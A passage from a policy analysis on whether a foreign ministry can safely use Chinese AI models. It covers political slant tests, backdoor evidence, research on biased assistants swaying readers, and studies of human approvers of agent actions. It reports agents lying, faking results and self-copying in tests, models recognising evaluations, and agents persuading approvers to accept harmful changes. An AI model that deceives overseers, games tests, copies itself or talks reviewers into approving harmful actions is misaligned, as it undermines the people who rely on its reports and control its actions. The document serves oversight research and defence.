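The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). Reuters reviewed 200 documents about agents running on models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, and found that the agents had lied, faked results and copied themselves in tests. Stan (2026), in *Chinese-powered AI agents show the same deception as their US rivals*, pointed out that American models have the same problem. The models that reached Hugging Face's live systems in July 2026 were also American.

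In early December 2026, GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments. The list did not include the ministry's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was then a month old. CAISI has typically taken about a month to publish an assessment of a new Chinese model, so a government that wants to use the latest weights will often have to test them itself.

### Official Chinese positions

Chinese law explains some of these models' refusals. Rules from 2022 and 2023 require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values" and to refuse to generate content that subverts state power, according to *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security. Developers must register public-facing products and pass a security assessment before launch. Remler wants a tougher American policy on Chinese AI, but the report is describing published rules here, and CrowdStrike cites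 the same requirement.

CAISI asks models questions about sensitive subjects and calculates what share of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points their answers agree with. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot, and reported that the model agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. DeepSeek's R1-0528 agreed with about the same share in Chinese.

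CAISI's earlier report found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. One of them, V3.1, did so in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI changed its questions between the two reports, so these figures do not show that Kimi is more slanted than V3.1.

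The gap between languages could come from deliberate censorship by the developer or from training data. A developer that has to satisfy Chinese regulators would naturally focus on answers in Chinese. But text published in China is also censored, so a model could pick up official positions from it without being trained to censor. Comparing models from several countries on the same Chinese questions helps only a little, because American developers may have used different Chinese texts. R1's refusals are easier to attribute, since a model that plans an answer and then withholds it is probably following a learned rule.

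American models can be slanted too. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) discusses CrowdStrike's results alongside the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Remler, Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western models reflect Western political values and could subtly influence their users. CAISI's test measures agreement only with Chinese positions, so an American model could score close to zero and still repeat Washington's view of a dispute. CAISI's comparisons also included no European models, so the ministry cannot tell from them how Mistral's would have done.

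The ministry should write its own version of CAISI's test for the border assessment, using both sides' claims about the dispute, in every language its staff use. The low score in Spanish is encouraging for a Spanish-speaking ministry but may not hold for a subject outside CAISI's questions. The test would not measure how much a slanted draft would change the minister's mind.

### The House committees' warning about ordinary tests

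"Beijing's AI Playbook", the House committees' report that likens Chinese models to Huawei's equipment, came out in November 2026. It uses Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor as case studies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Finding 5 of the report is that the risks are growing as Chinese models become more capable, and that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

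The committees' chairmen openly advocate limiting the use of these models. When they announced the inquiry in April, they had already concluded that two of the companies' choices "threaten critical infrastructure Americans use every day" (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). This is a reason to look closely at the evidence for Finding 5, though it does not make the finding wrong.

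As evidence of growing risk, the House Homeland Security Committee cites GLM-5.3's ability to build complete exploits and the low cost of removing its safeguards, which it estimates at a few thousand dollars in computing. It also describes break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model.

These dangers are serious, but they come from criminals misusing a model, not from the model harming its owner. The ministry would not make the banks safer by refusing to run DeepSeek. Users can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models, as CAISI's warning about self-hosted models implies. On the risk to owners, the committees accept that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the danger of user data going to China, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence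 on Chinese AI* (2026).

Research outside the report better supports the claim about ordinary evaluations. R1 would have scored well on a standard programming test, because such tests do not mention Tibet. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research put several Chinese models in fictional situations that threatened their goals or continued operation, and measured whether they treated the situation as a test. Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent, GLM-5.1 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent, according to MEXC. The researchers attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, not to better behaviour.

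Claude Opus 4.6 also recognised most of the British government's tests, so this ability does not separate Chinese models from American ones. The two sets of tests were different, so the scores do not show which country's models are better at recognising tests. Ordinary evaluations can miss important behaviour in any advanced model, and Finding 5 would be more accurate without the reference to China.

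### No public proof of a planted backdoor

No public source has shown a deliberately planted backdoor in a major released model, whether Chinese, American or European. Matsuoka searched the evidence up to August 2026 and found no confirmed case, and none of the later tests described here found one. CrowdStrike's study of R1 comes closest, but CrowdStrike doubts that anybody intended the effect.

Chinese law gives the state a way to ask for one. Remler cites the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work. The law is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is not evidence that any developer has received or carried out such a request.

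The official tests add little reassurance because they cover hijacking, harmful requests and political talking points but do not search for hidden triggers. Just Security lists backdoors among the things a security standard could measure, but existing scanners mainly find crude ones.

Governments may know more than they publish. The House report has a classified annex, and its authors received classified briefings. A foreign ministry without access to the classified material cannot tell whether it contains proof of sabotage or only more examples of weak safeguards and Chinese state support for developers.

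## Analysis that influences decisions without executing anything

A slanted model can harm the ministry only if officials act on what it writes. They do act on the border assessment, so premise 4 of the execution argument, that harm comes only through effects that pass the gate, fails in this case. Suppose a desk officer opens the saved draft and uses most of it in a briefing under her own name. Her director then cuts the briefing to one page for the minister, and the page no longer shows which sentences came from a model.

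How much this matters depends on how far slanted assistance changes people's minds, and on whether they notice in time to correct for it.

### How a true account can mislead

A model can slant an assessment in at least six ways without stating anything false.

| Route | What the model does | Example in the border assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Includes more of the true facts that favour one side | Eight incidents that support its home state's claim and four that support the ministry's |
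| Omission | Leaves out a single fact that would change the conclusion | No mention of a treaty that settled part of the border |
| Framing | Describes the facts so that one consideration dominates | The dispute as a threat to trade, not a question of law |
| Ranking | Orders the options or recommends one | Joint administration first, and arbitration, which the ministry might win, last |
| Translation | Picks one of several defensible renderings | "Demands" where the original could equally mean "asks" |
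| Summary | Shortens a text unevenly | A report's main finding without its authors' doubts |

Small translation choices can matter a great deal in territorial disputes. The English text of UN Security Council Resolution 242 (1967) calls for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has "des territoires occupés", which can mean "from *the* occupied territories", and diplomats have argued ever since about whether the resolution means all the territories.

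A slanted selection of facts is harder to deal with than a false statement, which an official can look up. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts about the border, ten for each side, and each one doubles the odds that its side has the better claim. Someone who knew all 20 would think the claims equally good. The minister, who starts out undecided, reads a draft with eight facts for the home state and four for the ministry. If he takes them as a fair sample, he will put the odds at 2⁸/2⁴, or 16 to 1, in the home state's favour, a probability of about 94 per cent. An official who checks all 12 facts will find no mistakes, and to find the eight missing ones she has to research the dispute herself.

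### Experiments with slanted assistants

Slanted assistance influences real readers, though less mechanically than this. In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly instructed to argue for one side. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote alone.

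Their opinions shifted too. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who wrote alone. The shift was about 0.2 standard deviations whichever side the assistant took. If opinions follow a bell curve, roughly 58 per cent of the assisted writers ended up closer to the assistant's side than the typical unassisted writer. Few noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who already agreed with the assistant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

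Several of the same researchers, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two further experiments with 2,582 people in total, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, on standardised testing in schools, a slanted assistant shifted participants' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested words. Opinions shifted less among people who instead read the same arguments as a list before writing. A slanted model may influence the desk officer who writes with its help more than the minister who only reads the result.

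*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the most direct test of political decisions. In the study, 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, each consulted a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. One task was to divide a city's remaining budget among education, welfare, public safety and veterans. Democrats who consulted the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal chatbot cut public safety's share by 6.6 points.

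Just over half of the people who used a slanted chatbot recognised its bias, but it seemed to influence them as much as those who did not. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI above average were swayed a little less in some comparisons. Both findings are tentative because the groups were small and the researchers could not randomly assign people to notice bias or know about AI. The slanted chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques as the neutral one and differed mainly in framing. The conservative chatbot emphasised citizens' safety, and the liberal one emphasised a fairer society.

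None of these experiments limited the assistant to true statements. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested accurate summaries on 1,912 Americans, who read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and student protests in 1968. Some read summaries from Wikipedia and others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o's ordinary summaries left readers 0.14 standard deviations more liberal than Wikipedia's did, although nobody had asked for a slant. When the researchers asked for a liberal framing, the difference doubled to 0.28. A conservative framing moved readers 0.13 standard deviations in the conservative direction, mostly those who were already conservative.

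These effects are small, a tenth or a fifth of a point on a five-point scale, but they come from two short texts that a fact-checker would have passed.

Uneven summaries can have larger effects. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that AI summaries changed the sentiment of product reviews in 26.5 per cent of cases. Among 70 people, 84 per cent of those who read a summary would have bought the product, compared with 52 per cent of those who read the original review. The researchers chose the summaries that had changed the reviews the most, so the typical effect must be smaller. They also tested mostly small models that are now old.

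The best evidence on ranking comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly marked as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4 per cent of people chose one. When a chatbot listed them first but described them neutrally, 26.8 per cent did, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored titles, 61.2 per cent chose one.

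A chatbot told to hide its promotion still got 40.7 per cent, and fewer than one person in six reported any bias. The study tested two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Qwen, and three American ones, and their results did not differ significantly. People choosing a free e-book have little reason to be careful, but the pattern suggests that the ministry should worry more about the model's comments on a list than about the list's order.

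### Whether warnings protect people

Warning officials that the model may be slanted might not reduce its influence on them. In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci's team told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither group's views shifted less than those of people who got no warning. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

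Warnings have worked better in conversations. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk to chatbots instructed to change their minds about housing and other political issues. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that someone can instruct a language model to persuade, and that it may present information selectively. This cut the change in their opinions by about 48 per cent. Also telling participants which side the chatbot would take made no significant difference, which is useful to a ministry that does not know how its model is slanted.

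How much a warning reduces a chatbot's persuasiveness depends on its content. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested a persuasive chatbot on 1,500 British adults. Without any label, it moved them 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label, the shift was 13.1 points, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. Showing people the chatbot's purpose and instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found, in an experiment with 2,144 Americans, that a message describing ChatGPT as biased against the participant's party reduced persuasion by 28 per cent. Participants who saw the message also argued back more.

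Knowing that a model is foreign seems to help much less. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) introduced GPT-4o to 403 Americans as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". The Chinese label made people trust the model's intentions less, but the model persuaded them just as well. The ministry's staff know where their model comes from, but the experiment suggests that knowing this will not protect them.

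Warnings may fail in writing tasks because people treat the words on the page as their own. In the three experiments where a warning worked, participants were arguing with a chatbot and could treat it as an opponent. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a warning would help the minister more than the desk officer, provided the minister can still see which parts came from the model. Even the most effective warning in those experiments removed only about half of the effect.

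### Trained analysts

Nearly all the participants in these studies were members of the public who spent a few minutes on a subject they had no duty to understand. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose obscure topics for their opinion task, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which chatbots had already proved persuasive. Most of the assistants were much more one-sided than a careful developer would make them. The researchers usually measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the effects may fade.

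People with firm views are harder to persuade. The Star's *Studies* (2025) reported that partisan chatbots, including one based on DeepSeek, shifted Donald Trump's supporters towards Kamala Harris by almost four points on a 100-point scale before the 2024 election. A diplomat with ten years of experience on the border, and with cables and colleagues to consult, would probably shift even less.

But experts are also susceptible to framing. In a 2014 study by Valerie Reyna and colleagues, American intelligence officers and college students answered 30 questions about risky choices, worded in terms of either gains or losses. The wording swayed the officers more than the students, and the officers were more confident in their answers. The study did not involve AI or questions about intelligence work, but the result is a reason not to assume that training solves the problem.

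Experts' conclusions also depend on how someone sets up the question. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) discusses a project in which 29 teams of qualified researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their results differed because of choices such as which factors each team considered relevant. Neither expertise nor prior beliefs explained the differences. A model that writes the first draft of an assessment makes many of those choices before the expert starts work.

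Intelligence agencies have standards meant to catch this sort of error. The US directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, express uncertainty and consider alternative explanations. A companion directive, ICD 206, covers citing sources. The ministry could apply the same rules to a model's draft, which would expose unsupported claims. But a slanted draft could technically comply by citing real documents, admitting uncertainty and including a weak version of the alternative explanation.

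Formal methods for weighing alternatives have a modest record even among human analysts. In 2019, Dhami, Belton and Mandel tested the best-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, on 50 intelligence analysts. They found mixed evidence that it reduced the tendency to favour a first guess, and some signs that it made judgements less consistent.

There seem to be no published experiments on trained analysts working with a slanted model. An intelligence agency could run one quite cheaply by giving two groups of analysts the same file and differently slanted drafts. Until someone does, the ministry should expect its specialists to resist the slant better than the public on subjects they know, and perhaps not much better on other subjects.

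### Human advisers are slanted too

A defender of the model can point out that ministers have always used slanted sources. Ambassadors grow fond of the countries where they serve, and foreign broadcasters promote their governments. *Foreign influencer operations* (2026) cites research in 19 countries that found watching CGTN, China's international state television channel, shifted viewers' attitudes towards China. Evidence on less open influence is scarcer. Kao, a political scientist who studied a Beijing-backed newspaper during Taiwan's 2020 election, says there is little evidence on the effects of such outlets.

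This is a fair objection to anyone who would reject a model for a degree of slant that they accept in an ambassador. But it doesn't make premise 4 true, because the premise is false of ambassadors too. An ambassador with no access to the ministry's computer systems can still do harm by giving slanted advice.

One difference between a model and a human adviser that also affects the size of the risk is that many officials may consult the same model. Suppose five officials vote on whether to concede part of the border, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If a shared assistant raises each official's chance of voting to concede from 50 to 58 per cent, the shift Jakesch and colleagues found, the chance of a majority for conceding rises from 50 to about 65 per cent. If the officials had five advisers with different slants, those slants would partly cancel out. *AI-Mediated Communication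 Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) reports simulations of a social network where 60 per cent of people wrote with the same AI. Average opinion on abortion always moved towards the AI's bias, and it moved furthest when opinion had been almost evenly divided.

A newspaper's slant is also public, so rivals and scholars can point it out, whereas a model answers one official's question in private and may give her colleague a different answer. An adviser can lose her job for misleading the minister, and a model doesn't have that reason to be careful.

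In other respects the model is easier to manage than an ambassador. The ministry can keep every draft and ask the same question a thousand times with the countries' names swapped.

### Asking several models

The ministry could give the same question to models from different countries and compare the answers. If each of three models has a 30 per cent chance of leaving out a crucial treaty, and their omissions are independent, all three will leave it out 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). But if the treaty is missing from web pages that all three learned from, they will tend to omit it together, and in the worst case the second and third answers will add nothing. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) notes that people's pooled judgements also improve when their errors are independent but can get worse when they influence one another. The ministry should therefore not show one model another's draft.

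Models can share errors for several reasons. Developers in different countries collect much of the same text from the public web, tune their models towards the same benchmarks, and sometimes train one model on another's answers. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese changed this only slightly.

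Using models from different countries helps more against deliberate slant, because an American and a Chinese developer seldom have reason to favour the same side in a dispute. Two models from the same country offer less protection. When CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) asked four Chinese models about various countries' policies on Taiwan, all four defaulted to Beijing's position in 42 to 86 per cent of answers.

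Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that an assessment is complete. Disagreement is more useful because it gives the desk officer specific points to look up.

### Original documents and a first draft by hand

If the harness attaches the original document to every claim, an official can catch false statements, loose translations and uneven summaries. This works only if she opens the documents, and many readers do not. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research showing that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click the links below it. It also cites a study in which AI summaries made polarised online discussions look balanced.

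Checking original documents can reveal what the model left out only if someone other than the model chooses the documents. The ministry's archivist could compile the list of treaties and incidents, or the desk officer could run an ordinary keyword search. This takes longer, but it is the only one of these steps that directly checks for omissions.

Another safeguard is for the official to write her own assessment before she sees the model's, though the model's can still influence her. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Experienced diplomats may be less willing to change a considered view of a border than volunteers were to change a quick impression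 of some faces.

The main benefit of having the official write her own analysis before reading the model's is that it leaves a record. The ministry can compare that analysis with her revised version and ask her to support each change with a document, which distinguishes changes based on new information from changes that merely defer to the model. But she has to do the work the model was supposed to save her, so the ministry would probably reserve this method for its most important papers.

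### Keeping the model off some subjects

The ministry could also bar a foreign model from subjects that involve its home state's interests. France's digital directorate goes further with DeepSeek, which it recommends only for generating code.

The CEIAS experiment shows that such a rule is harder to write than it sounds. CEIAS asked the four models the same 40 questions about 36 countries and Taiwan. On politically sensitive topics, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 switched to official Chinese messages in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek V3.2 in about a quarter, even when the question was about human rights in Estonia. The topic triggered the switch, regardless of the country's relations with China. A rule barring only questions about China would therefore miss much of the problem. Barring a list of topics such as sovereignty, human rights and political opposition would work better.

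The rule should also account for the language of the question. On the ten worst topics, the share of answers with substantial Chinese messaging rose from 24 per cent in English to 59 per cent in Mandarin. For Zhipu's GLM-5, the share rose from 8 to 62 per cent, so a test only in English would have found little of this messaging.

These figures are rough. CEIAS asked each question once in each language, reached the models through an intermediary that may have altered their behaviour, and had another AI model score the answers. It also counted only inserted Chinese content, which most officials would notice, so an answer that left out a treaty would have counted as clean.

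Any list of barred subjects will have gaps, because a state's interests can extend to a forecast of gas prices or the translation of a shipping contract. But a bar has a large advantage over warnings and careful reading because it works even if nobody notices the slant. The ministry also loses little by barring the model from assessing the border dispute, because its own diplomats know the subject and can write the assessment. They could still show the model a finished draft, if it is not too secret, and ask which documents they have missed, since they could look up each suggestion.

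## Whether human approvers catch bad proposals

Even if the ministry keeps the model off the border dispute, the model still works on the network and the visa code, and a person has to approve every firewall change and every piece of code. Premise 3, that the gate can separate acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones, therefore depends largely on how well people review the model's work.

Suppose the agent proposes opening the visa database to an address that is missing from the ministry's register of buildings. The approver could let this through for different reasons. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. The approver sees the mismatch but assumes the agent has newer information. Another is approval fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from answering too many requests. A tired approver may not check the register at all. The agent could also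 persuade the approver, who objects at first but consents after reading its explanation that the embassy has changed its internet provider. Reducing the number of requests would help with fatigue, but an approver with plenty of time could still be persuaded.

### Automation bias in a security task

Horowitz and Kahn (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person judged ten pictures, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, an AI or a human analyst gave a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and the person could change their answer.

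People who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time after receiving its advice. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. A one-day course on AI might therefore make a ministry's approvers more trusting, although the experiment measured what people already knew and did not train anyone.

Switching was often the right choice because the advice was often correct. Participants also had good reason to want help, since in the practice rounds they identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. A network engineer should be much better at judging a firewall rule.

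Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent of cases and the public in 18 per cent. When the AI was right, both groups still kept their own answer in about 45 per cent of the trials counted. An approver who did the same would hold up many useful changes.

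The cadets' training may explain their lower error rate, but the experiment cannot prove it. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets knew more about AI to begin with.

Approvers may also do worse than the participants in both experiments, because the participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, while an approver usually sees the agent's proposal first. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that people rely less on a machine's bad advice if they have to decide before seeing it.

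Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. An approver could therefore come to trust a model with a backdoor before anything triggers the backdoor.

### Officials and doctors

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published experiments on public-sector decisions. They showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and said it came from either an algorithm or a human expert. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, and an experiment with Dutch civil servants had the same result. This is evidence against the idea that people trust machines more than experts, but it does not show that people catch bad advice, since they may follow a mistaken expert too.

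In one of the experiments with the public, participants followed the advice more readily when it predicted that a teacher from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority would perform poorly. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because they took part soon after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. If people scrutinise advice less when it fits their expectations, approvers may readily accept a proposal to block traffic from a country the ministry already distrusts.

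Medical experts occasionally accept wrong AI advice, even in their own field. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists and other medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with an AI's help. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice 38 times, or in about 7 per cent of assessments, and corrected a mistaken one after right advice 29 times. Time pressure made the errors larger but not more frequent. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial in which systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect.

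*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. All four of the others used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the evidence of bias was much weaker in the few studies among the nine that did the same. This is encouraging for the ministry, whose approvers would be engineers doing their own job.

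Even experts may take the easier option, and most approval screens make consent easier than refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when doing so took extra effort. If approving a firewall change takes one click, but refusing it requires a written reason and a call to an embassy, the ministry's own procedure biases approvers toward consent.

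### What approval rates show

Coding agents provide the best data on approval fatigue, because many of them ask permission before running a command. Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93 per cent.

A high approval rate alone does not show that users are making mistakes. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a perfect approver will approve 99.9 per cent of all requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving, but most of those approvals could still be correct. To measure errors, someone has to plant requests that the approver should refuse.

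Anthropic tested human approvers by changing the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

These figures probably understate what a ministry's approver would catch. The testers worked in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of theirs, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing approval requests with an automated check. But low stakes do not easily explain the decline during a session, since the testers had no more at stake at the start than at the end.

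People did better in another experiment but still approved many actions they should have rejected. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who received ordinary permission requests approved 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Participants who had first written their own permission rules approved 67 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The two figures are not directly comparable because the rules affected which actions participants saw, but the results give the ministry no reason to let each approver write the rules.

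Approvers also cannot judge some requests from what the screen shows. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

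Users review more carefully when an agent asks them to approve something larger. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Many of the rejected plans may be matters of taste, but users are evidently reading them. The ministry's approver could review the plan for connecting a new embassy building, and the gate could then check that each command stayed within that plan.

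### Persuading the approver

The dangerous commands in Anthropic's test came with no argument for approving them. A language model can write one, and experiments on political opinion show how persuasive model-written arguments can be.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) had 820 people debate either a human or GPT-4 online. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent moved towards its position were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between humans. If a human debater had an even chance of moving someone, GPT-4's chance would be nearly 65 per cent. Without the personal information, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human, according to *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024).

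A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), found that using personal information to tailor the argument added less than one point of persuasion on a 100-point scale. Almost 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with 19 models. Telling the model to use facts and evidence helped more, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

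This also reduced accuracy. When one version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of its claims as accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. Models apparently persuade by making many relevant claims, and make more errors as they try to add more.

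The developer can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues took a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained a second model to choose among its possible replies by predicting which would shift a person's opinion most. This made the Llama model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a hostile developer would not need its largest model to persuade people.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 elite competitive debaters. The debaters chose the issues and researched them in advance, but the models still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further. The models averaged 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI.

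How far these results apply to an official approving an action depends on what she can check. Unlike a participant discussing housing policy, the approver of a firewall change can look up the right answer in a register. She also has a duty to get it right, and she must say yes or no. If she firmly opposes a proposal, a shift of ten points on an agreement scale would still leave her refusing it. The results are probably most relevant to doubtful cases that rest on judgement, such as whether an unusual design in the visa code is acceptable.

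The way models persuade is still a concern, because an approver with five minutes cannot verify 25 claims about why a change is safe. The ministry can limit this by showing her the proposed change and the matching register entry, restricting the agent's explanation to two sentences, and not letting the agent reply to objections. Removing the conversation alone would not be enough, because in the 2025 study a single 200-word message had roughly two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. The harness should also withhold the approver's name and history from the model, which has no downside for the ministry and makes the disagreement over personal information less important.

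### A thousand proposals a day

Suppose the ministry's agents make 1,000 proposals a day, one in a thousand is harmful, and the approver catches 80 per cent of the harmful ones. The number that get through in a year is

365 × 1,000 × 0.001 × (1 − 0.8) = 73

The assumption of 80 per cent is generous, because an approver who worked eight hours without a break would have 29 seconds for each proposal. If she also refused 1 per cent of the harmless proposals, she would make about ten mistaken refusals a day and 0.8 correct ones. Her colleagues would complain, because more than nine in ten of her refusals would be wrong.

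The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions.

| Arrangement | Harmful proposals approved per year |
|---|---|
| One approver sees everything and catches 80 per cent | 73 |
| One approver sees everything and catches 13.6 per cent, as Anthropic's testers did | 315 |
| Rules admit 900 harmless routine proposals a day. The approver sees the other 100 and catches 90 per cent | 37 |
| Fixed prohibitions stop half the harmful proposals. The approver catches 80 per cent of the rest | 37 |
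| Two independent approvers see everything and each catches 80 per cent | 15 |
| Two approvers each catch 80 per cent, but both always miss the same tenth of harmful proposals | 41 |
| Prohibitions stop half, rules admit the routine proposals, and two independent approvers each catch 90 per cent of the rest | 2 |

Reducing the number of reviews helps only if the rules automatically approve the right proposals. If a tenth of the harmful proposals were among the 900 that no one reviewed, about 37 a year would get through unreviewed. The approver would miss another 33, for a total of about 69, and almost all the benefit would disappear. The ministry should therefore limit automatic approval to actions that cannot do much harm, such as reading firewall rules.

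A fixed prohibition, such as a rule against opening the database to the entire internet, works equally well at any hour, and no argument from the agent can change it. But engineers can only prohibit what they can describe in advance, so some proposals still need a person to review them.

### When a second reviewer adds little

A second approver looks like the best single improvement in the table, but only if the two approvers make independent errors. In the sixth row, they share a blind spot, and each catches eight-ninths of the harmful proposals outside it. Together they miss every harmful proposal in the blind spot and one in 81 of the rest, for a total of one-ninth of all harmful proposals, or 41 a year.

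Two engineers could easily miss the same problem, since they may have had the same training or rely on the same outdated register. If both read a summary that the agent wrote, one misleading sentence can deceive them both. The first may also check less carefully because a second check is coming, and the second because the first has already approved the change.

Anthropic's experiment shows that people and automated checks can miss the same dangerous commands. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. Human testers caught 137 of the commands it blocked (about 15 per cent) but only six of those it missed (about 5 per cent). If the errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The difference suggests that some commands were harder for both to recognise.

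The ministry can make the two reviewers less likely to make the same errors by giving them different information and different questions. One could compare the address with the register while the other calls the embassy to ask whether it needs the connection. Neither should see the other's decision before making their own. If the developer is hostile, all these calculations overestimate how many bad proposals the reviewers will catch, as other catch rates do.

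### Using approvers well

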